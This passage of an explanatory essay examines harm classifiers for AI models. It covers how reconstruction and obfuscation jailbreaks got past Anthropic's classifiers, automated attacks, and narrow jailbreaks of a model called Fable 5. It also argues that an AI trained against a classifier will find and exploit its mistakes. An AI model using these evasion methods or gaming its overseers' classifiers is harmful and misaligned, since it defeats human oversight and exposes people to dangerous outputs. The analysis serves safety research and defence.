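Surprisingly, the classifiers were better at catching answers to unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak than to familiar ones. One possible reason is that the unfamiliar jailbreaks made Claude's answers worse, and strange, low-quality answers looked more suspicious. A classifier that relied on this would have learned a cue that works only against clumsy attacks. Sharma and colleagues also point out that the answers may not have differed much from the training data, even though the prompts did.

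### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Further testing revealed a gap between the two classifiers, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited it. A reconstruction attack scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, and Claude puts them together. An obfuscation attack gets Claude to disguise its answer, sometimes so well that nobody could recognise the harm without reading the prompt. A classifier that sees only one side of the conversation may therefore miss the harm.

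These attacks make Claude less useful to the attacker because they impair its reasoning. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. Because the second attack did less damage, Cunningham and colleagues worry that attackers could find methods that preserve even more of the model's ability.

Anthropic's solution was an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then keeps reading as Claude writes, judging each part of the answer in the context of the whole conversation. Anthropic then reduced the compute the system needed in two steps. The table counts high-risk jailbreaks, which are those that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Compute is shown relative to the first system.

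| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The second row alone is weak evidence of an improvement. At the first system's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks, and a fall from four to two could easily be chance. The last three systems together had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. This is stronger evidence, although the later systems also used newer models and the attackers faced partly different questions.

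### Was the concept wrong?

The exchange classifier learned from the same kind of data as the earlier classifiers, and its constitution covered the same kinds of weapon. Cunningham and colleagues didn't train it specially to judge exchanges, but gave their standard prompt classifier the answers as well. If it then recognises a disguised answer, its concept must already have covered such answers, and the old design missed them because it judged prompts and answers separately. This is a strong argument that the attacks exploited the implementation. The case resembles that of GPT-3 and the garden scene, where the same weights gave a better verdict after a change in procedure.

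The argument that the attacks reveal a wrong concept starts from a limit on what the old answer classifier could learn. It saw only the answer, not the prompt, so at best it could learn the probability that the rules forbid an exchange containing that answer. Suppose a passage about mixing flavourings appears 9,999 times in conversations about cooking and once as code for something dangerous. The best possible estimate of that probability is 0.0001, so the classifier passes the passage every time, including when it is code for something dangerous.

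Such a classifier has learned to estimate whether a text looks harmful, but the rules are about whether the exchange is harmful. These are different concepts, though they agree on nearly all ordinary text. More examples of the same kind or a larger model would not help, because the estimate is already perfect.

Both arguments are partly right. The answer classifier on its own had the wrong concept and could not have learned the right one. The system as a whole had both the prompt and the answer but never evaluated them together, which is a fault in the implementation. Choi and Kwon's guards differed because no part of those systems had the missing information.

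An exploitable implementation therefore seems to describe the system as a whole better than a wrong concept does. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from classifying the prompt and answer together. The exchange classifier was a larger model than the old answer classifier, so some of the improvement may come from using a more capable model. Researchers could check this by giving one classifier the same attacked answers with and without the prompts.

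It is also unclear what the exchange classifier recognises. Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction attacks often become detectable once Claude starts to answer, because the reassembled text looks like the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block. In those cases, the classifier may be detecting the disguise rather than the dangerous chemistry. That is fine for a filter, but it is little evidence of whether the classifier has a concept of dangerous chemistry that survives being disguised.

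### A probe that screens everything

The exchange classifier increased the safeguards' compute use by 50%, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for a way to screen ordinary traffic with less compute. The final system first screens traffic using a probe on Claude's activations, which adds almost no compute because Claude computes them anyway. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate exchange classifier. For those cases, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

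Training the probe risked teaching it the wrong concept, because each label applies to a complete exchange but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to discuss weapons. Half the copies of this paragraph are then labelled "harmful", so ordinary training would push its harm score towards 50%.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight to errors at tokens where the probe's own score was high, making the weight proportional to eᶻ for a score of z. With scores of −3 in the opening paragraph and 3 at a later point, the weights are about 0.0025 and 0.9975, so the probe can leave the opening at −3 with almost no penalty. Any high score in a harmless conversation also gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token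 would not trigger a flag. These changes leave the labels the same, so the training method can affect the concept the probe learns even when the rules are fixed.

The probe and the separate classifier worked better together than either did alone, apparently because they made different mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, internal representations are also much harder for an attacker to manipulate than Claude's answers. Chua and colleagues' results only partly support this, because persona framing left the harmfulness signal in place but code obfuscation weakened it. The objection that probes mostly respond to wording may also apply to this probe, because it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

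The final system flagged 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic during a month-long trial. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported for the original system. A closer comparison is the 0.073% in the table, which Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design. The drop from that figure is about a third.

Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to discover. None found a universal jailbreak. This is an impressive result for a system that uses so little compute, but one failure is far too few to tell whether the remaining mistakes come mainly from a wrong concept or from the implementation.

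### When a search succeeds where people failed

Participants in Anthropic's programme never got the version with two exchange classifiers to answer all the questions in full detail. Experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that version, but they needed automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported an automated attack that got past the first generation of Constitutional Classifiers.

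People's failed attempts show how hard the classifiers' mistakes are for people to find, but not how many mistakes there are. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 198,000 attempts on the final system were independent and that none produced a universal jailbreak. With 95% confidence, the true success rate could then be as high as about 3 in 198,000, or 1 in 66,000. At that rate, a program that made ten million attempts would find about 150 universal jailbreaks. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from near misses, but a program can also learn from them and keep trying without fatigue slowing it down.

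When an automated search succeeds after people have failed, it shows that the classifier still had serious mistakes. It also suggests that hours of human red teaming are a poor basis for predicting what a determined attacker with a computer could do. The classifier is still useful, because forcing attackers to build special tools will stop many of them.

We also can't tell from this what kind of mistake the search found, since a search could succeed against either system A or system B. Attacks by people are often easier to interpret because they are based on an idea, such as hiding a message in pieces, that suggests what the classifier failed to do. An automated attack may not be based on any such idea, so researchers would have to check whether people still recognise the harmful request in the attacked texts, and then apply the transfer test.

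### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

The difference between kinds of jailbreak became a political matter in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that watch for cyberattacks and pass suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote in the system card, its report on the model's abilities and safety tests, that the classifiers were effective enough that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. Three days after the release, the US government restricted foreigners' access to the model because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut the model down for everyone.

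Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the evidence as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no company could release a new model if a jailbreak of this kind were enough reason to withdraw it.

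The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the report had come from researchers at Amazon, and in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates a safety margin around the harmful ones, much like the margin Ziegler wished Redwood had used. Anthropic distinguishes three levels of jailbreak severity. A minor jailbreak gets a request in this margin past the classifiers, a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

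Anthropic put the Amazon case in the minor category. If that is right, the classifier departed from its deliberately broad rule but not from the human concept of harm, so the case is little evidence that it learned the wrong concept. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though it reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Such cases are also hard to judge in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws and it may not be clear from a request which of them sent it.

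The repair was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests in everyday programming. The technique might fail because the classifier is better at recognising attacks, or just because it is more likely to flag code in general. Redwood's retraining raised the same doubt. Blocking one technique also doesn't show that the new classifier stops other attacks of the same kind.

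How much a jailbreak unlocks is a good measure of how dangerous it is, but a poor guide to whether the classifier has a wrong concept or a flaw in its implementation. The programming error in the first system could have allowed a universal jailbreak, exposing answers to every question, while the classifier's verdicts were correct. A wrong concept can also produce only a narrow jailbreak, if the misleading cue occurs in a single topic.

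Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Earlier that month, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), the head of the UK institute's red team had described "substantial progress" towards one, including a jailbreak, developed within hours, that got malicious answers to single questions.

### Changing the rules themselves

Fable 5 also launched with nearly all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic did this deliberately, because using a crude classifier let it release the model sooner than waiting for a precise one. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic, with advice from experts, rewrote the constitution to include detailed permissions for many harmless uses, then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier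 sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

The exchange classifier had kept the same rules and changed what the classifier could read. Here the developers changed the rules, because the old ones required many of the false alarms. Those false alarms were therefore not evidence that the classifier had failed to learn its concept. Someone who saw only the verdicts might well have thought it had failed, since a system that refuses to explain a blood test doesn't seem to understand what a biological weapon is.

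The newer models keep this arrangement. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) lists safeguards that stop the model from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic has also begun to have Claude rate the safety of a conversation right after each of its responses, a method described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). At a false alarm rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones. Since June, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, so those methods had gaps in real use as well as in red teaming.

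Self-assessment uses some models' ability to recognise harm in requests they comply with. It might fail if Claude misreads a disguised request both when answering it and when rating it. The 78% figure can't rule this out, because it measures agreement with another classifier, and the two would still agree if both missed the harm.

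## What follows when an AI system searches for the classifier's mistakes

A harm classifier can come under attack from the AI system it guards, as well as from people and the programs they run on purpose. Suppose developers train a chatbot by rewarding answers that the classifier passes. A harmful answer that the classifier mistakes for a harmless one earns the full reward, so training makes such answers more common. Something similar happens if a trained AI writes many plans and carries out the most effective one that the classifier accepts.

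### Rare mistakes in a large search

Suppose 0.003% of the plans an AI considers are harmful but pass the classifier, which is about how often injuries got past Redwood's classifier in ordinary stories. If the AI draws 100,000 plans independently, the chance that none of them is such a plan is 0.99997 to the power of 100,000, or about 5%. The chance of drawing at least one is therefore about 95%.

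An AI that finds a harmful plan the classifier has wrongly passed may still not choose it. If such plans are no more effective than others, the AI picks one about 0.003% of the time, however many plans it considers. If they are always more effective, perhaps because they skip precautions that take time or money, an AI that considers 100,000 plans picks one 95% of the time. If the classifier made a hundred times fewer mistakes, the AI would still pick one 95% of the time after considering ten million plans.

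Ordinary testing may not reveal such mistakes. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which a network had to tell apart points on two high-dimensional spheres with the same centre, one slightly larger than the other. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million test points. But its learned boundary was a stretched shape that crossed the spheres in places, so it would misclassify some points on them.

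A directed search can find a rare mistake in far fewer attempts than random guessing. Suppose a harmful text passes only if 15 yes-or-no features of its wording all have the right values. One combination in 2¹⁵, or 32,768, works, which is again about 0.003%. An attacker who tries combinations at random needs about 33,000 attempts on average. But if each correct feature lowers the classifier's harm score a little, the attacker can change one feature at a time and keep the changes that help, which takes at most 15 changes. This works whether the features are oddities of formatting, like g in system A, or wording cues that predict harm, like c in system B.

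*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR AI, gives a real example from the board game Go. It describes training a program to beat KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. The attacking program needed as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time to start winning decisively, or 6% against a hardened version.

KataGo's network evaluates positions, and the program can look ahead before it moves. An early attack won 99% of games when KataGo didn't look ahead, but failed once KataGo examined 32 positions. The network's weights were the same in both cases, so this attack fits the implementation reading, like GPT-3's mistake about the garden scene. A later attack still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions, although about 2,000 are enough for strongly superhuman play. The network seems to misjudge some positions so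 badly that looking ahead can't correct the error, which fits the concept reading better.

### When the classifier is part of the training

FAR AI argues that most plans for making advanced AI safe use helper systems, such as a harm classifier, to train or check a main system, and that these plans fail if the main system exploits its helpers. FAR AI rated five approaches by how able the main system would be to exploit a helper and how much incentive it would have, basing the ratings on its own judgement rather than on measurements.

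| Approach | How it works | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | A model trained on human judgements scores the main system's outputs during training | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | AI systems help people judge outputs that are hard to evaluate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | The main system copies examples of good behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
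| Iterated distillation and amplification | A model consults copies of itself, and a new model learns to imitate the group | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tool | A helper checks the main system but doesn't train it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive to exploit the classifier's mistakes is strongest when the main system is trained to increase the score the classifier gives it. The system doesn't have to search for the mistakes deliberately, because the training algorithm will find them. For example, reward models for language give high scores to some gibberish, so developers usually penalise the main system for producing outputs too different from its original ones.

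An auditing tool may be less safe than it seems, because developers will probably adjust an expensive model that fails and try again rather than abandon it. Suppose an audit catches an unsafe model 90% of the time. If developers test ten adjusted versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even if none of the adjustments made the model safer.

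FAR AI also points out that some mistakes are tolerable. A self-driving car that circles the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs is annoying, but not dangerous like one that crashes. FAR AI therefore considered the problem solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. In March 2023, it estimated a 20% chance of solving the problem before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance of solving it only afterwards, and a 35% chance of never solving it.

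FAR AI was most enthusiastic about methods that work even if the helpers are exploitable, because few people were working on them and they might well be feasible. One such method is to use several independent helpers, so that one may catch a harmful plan that another misses. How well this works depends on why the helpers make mistakes. Suppose each of two classifiers wrongly passes 0.003% of harmful plans, and an attacker submits 100,000 harmful plans chosen at random. The attacker has a 95% chance of getting at least one past a single classifier. If the two classifiers' mistakes are independent, both pass the same plan about once in a billion attempts, and the attacker's chance falls to about 0.01%. If both make the same mistakes because they have learned the same misleading cue, the chance stays at 95%.

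A second classifier gives less protection against a directed search than against a random one, even if its mistakes are unrelated to the first classifier's. If each classifier has 15 weak points of its own, adding the second means that a random search needs about a billion attempts instead of 33,000, but a directed search needs only 30 changes instead of 15. FAR AI therefore also recommends keeping the main system from querying helpers that it doesn't need for training. Separately built classifiers with hidden scores are a sensible remedy for flawed implementations. If the classifiers share a wrong concept, the checks have to use different kinds of evidence, such as a model's internal activations as well as its answers.

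Limiting the search can help whether the classifier has learned the wrong concept or has an exploitable implementation. For example, the AI can imitate people to generate several outputs, then take the best. If it chooses among 100 plans, the chance that the classifier has wrongly passed at least one of them is only 0.3%. But after 1,000 such choices, the AI has considered 100,000 plans and the chance is back to 95%. Limiting each search is therefore not enough if the AI makes many decisions and a single mistake would be catastrophic.

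### An AI that doesn't aim for a good score

Some alignment researchers object to having an AI search for highly rated plans at all. If the AI aims only for a high rating, it has a reason to look for the classifier's mistakes. Developers would then need a classifier that is right about every plan the AI could produce, and these researchers doubt that anyone can build one.

Part of the problem is statistical. Suppose many plans are equally good, and the rating of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of three plans will seem better than it is by 0.85 on average, and the best-looking of a million by 4.9. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. It affects anyone who chooses between options, but it is mild when there are only three ordinary ones.

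The proposed alternative is an AI that cares about people not getting hurt, rather than about having its plans judged harmless. Such an AI might misjudge a plan by accident, but it would have no reason to look for plans that fool it. If it could predict where its own thinking might go wrong, it would have a reason to avoid such plans. Developers could still use a classifier's scores as rewards in training, because the argument is about what the finished AI aims for.

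Critics reply that this moves the problem into training. If the rewards teach the AI to prevent complaints instead of injuries, it will work hard at preventing complaints, and by its own standards this won't be a mistake. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* noted that a plan the programmer considers an exploit can be a brilliant solution from the AI's point of view.

The critics' point is strongest if the AI has the wrong concept. An AI that judged like system A would also track harm, so it could notice that odd formatting changes its verdicts and learn to distrust those verdicts. An AI like system B would have nothing to compare its verdicts with. Not aiming for a score is therefore a promising remedy when the implementation is flawed. It would also spare an AI with the wrong concept some additional errors, but that AI would need better training data too, and people would have to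 keep checking what it had learned to care about.

### How close the learned concept has to be

A more optimistic view is that AI systems will learn human concepts well enough. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) compares learning values to learning faces. Programs that learn from photographs almost never generate a face without a nose, although a child drawing from memory may leave it out. A person writing down human values may likewise leave out something just as important, but Grace expects values learned from data to be close to the originals, and closer with more data. People's values also differ, so an AI whose values differed slightly from yours might be no worse than another person. Grace makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to have the values its developers wanted, since its real values could be almost anything.

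The argument works if "close" means close for every plan. Suppose plans have a true value from 0 to 100, and the AI's estimate is never off by more than 1. The plan with the highest estimate is then at most 2 points worse than the best plan, because the AI can overrate the plan it chooses by at most 1 and underrate the best plan by at most 1.

Training and testing mostly measure average error, though. If the estimate is off by 1 for nearly all plans but by 100 for 0.003% of them, the average error rises only from 1 to 1.003, but a large search may choose a worthless plan that the AI rates at 100. Grace's evidence from faces is about typical cases, so it doesn't show how bad the rare errors are.

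Critics of the comparison with faces similarly argued that a program that generates faces produces typical ones, whereas an AI pursuing a goal looks for extreme cases. The picture that scores highest on a face detector, they said, may not look human at all. Others responded that nobody generates faces by searching for the highest score, and that the picture that most strongly activates a person's own face detection might look grotesque too.

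A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explained how generating examples can turn into a search. In a video game, fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ random sequences of button presses might get past the first difficult opponent. A model that learned from a million random games would never have seen a successful one, so it would have to extrapolate if asked to produce one, even though successful games are technically part of the distribution it was learning. Highly effective plans may be just as rare in the data from which an AI learns about harm.

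On Grace's view, better data is the natural remedy for a slightly wrong concept. It may help less with a flawed implementation, since in Stutz and colleagues' experiments more training images did little against the usual attacks.

### Whether adversarial training can close the gap

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange in which two alignment researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, disagreed about whether better training could remove these errors. Yudkowsky expected standard training to leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns. He thought a powerful intelligence could find them and that more computing power would not remove them. Christiano thought a network needs to be larger to classify every slightly altered image correctly than to classify most of them correctly, but he expected adversarial training to work given a large enough network and enough data.

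The essay leans towards Christiano's view because of an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. They attacked adversarially trained image networks with changes of up to 30 units, on a scale where two photographs typically differ by about 130. These changes also altered which animal people saw, while random changes of the same size did not. The networks and people therefore shared some weaknesses. This is consistent with the attacked pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues thought no longer showed their original class. But the most robust image networks still do worse than people on attacked pictures.

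In the comments, one reader argued that adversarial examples show networks don't necessarily learn what we want. Networks relied too much on fine detail, the reader said, and gave confident answers even when the detail and the overall shape pointed to different classes. The reader suspected that adversarial training only treats the symptoms. Another replied that larger networks rely less on detail. On a test where shape and texture conflict, a very large network followed the shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. The first reader was not reassured, because it had taken a decade or more and an enormous dataset to correct one known difference, and others might remain.

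The same reader raised a problem that is harder to solve with scale. Adversarial training requires developers to decide which changes an attacker can make and to know the right label for each result. With images, they can assume a small change won't affect the label. But an AI searching for plans can change almost anything, so people would have to judge the strange plans it finds. This would be slow, and the plans might fool them too.

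Christiano's position supports adversarial training whichever reading is correct, because the training can teach a network a better concept or make its implementation of the concept more robust. But adversarial training only works where people can reliably label what the search finds. If Yudkowsky is right, keeping powerful searches away from the classifier would be safer, since neither repair would remove all the mistakes such a search could find.

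### If human concepts have no translation

All these remedies except limiting the search assume that an AI can represent what people mean by harm. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, considers the possibility that an advanced AI's concepts would differ so much from ours that a faithful translation of "harm" would be too long to fit inside it. Developers could not give such an AI human values or get it to follow instructions as people mean them. Even if it wanted to keep humans around, it would be protecting something that only roughly matched our idea of a human.

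In that case, every classifier the AI could learn would be like system B. More data would produce a different approximation, and a more robust implementation would apply the wrong concept more reliably. Monitoring the AI's activations would not help much either if, as Wentworth expects, interpretability tools find only weak correlations that fail in new situations. The remaining option would be to prevent a powerful AI from optimising against the classifier at all.

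Wentworth thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about how alien an AI's concepts will be. If Yudkowsky is wrong, most human concepts have a reasonably short translation into the AI's concepts, and the other remedies become possible again.

Yudkowsky replied that the answer may vary from concept to concept. He would not be surprised if an AI had a recognisable concept of an electron, but he expects larger differences for concepts that depend on the mind using them, such as "easy to understand", and he thinks human values are largely of this kind. If so, an AI might learn what a broken bone is more easily than what humiliation is, and success with a classifier for physical injuries would be weak evidence that a classifier for harm in general would also succeed.

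Another commenter argued that an AI that predicts people's behaviour well will probably represent their values, because those values affect what people do. Developers might then find and use that representation, though the AI would not necessarily share the values. Yudkowsky separately doubted whether current training methods could reliably point an AI at a chosen goal, even if it had the right concept. If they could not, the fault would be in the implementation, as it seems to be when language models recognise a harmful request and comply anyway.
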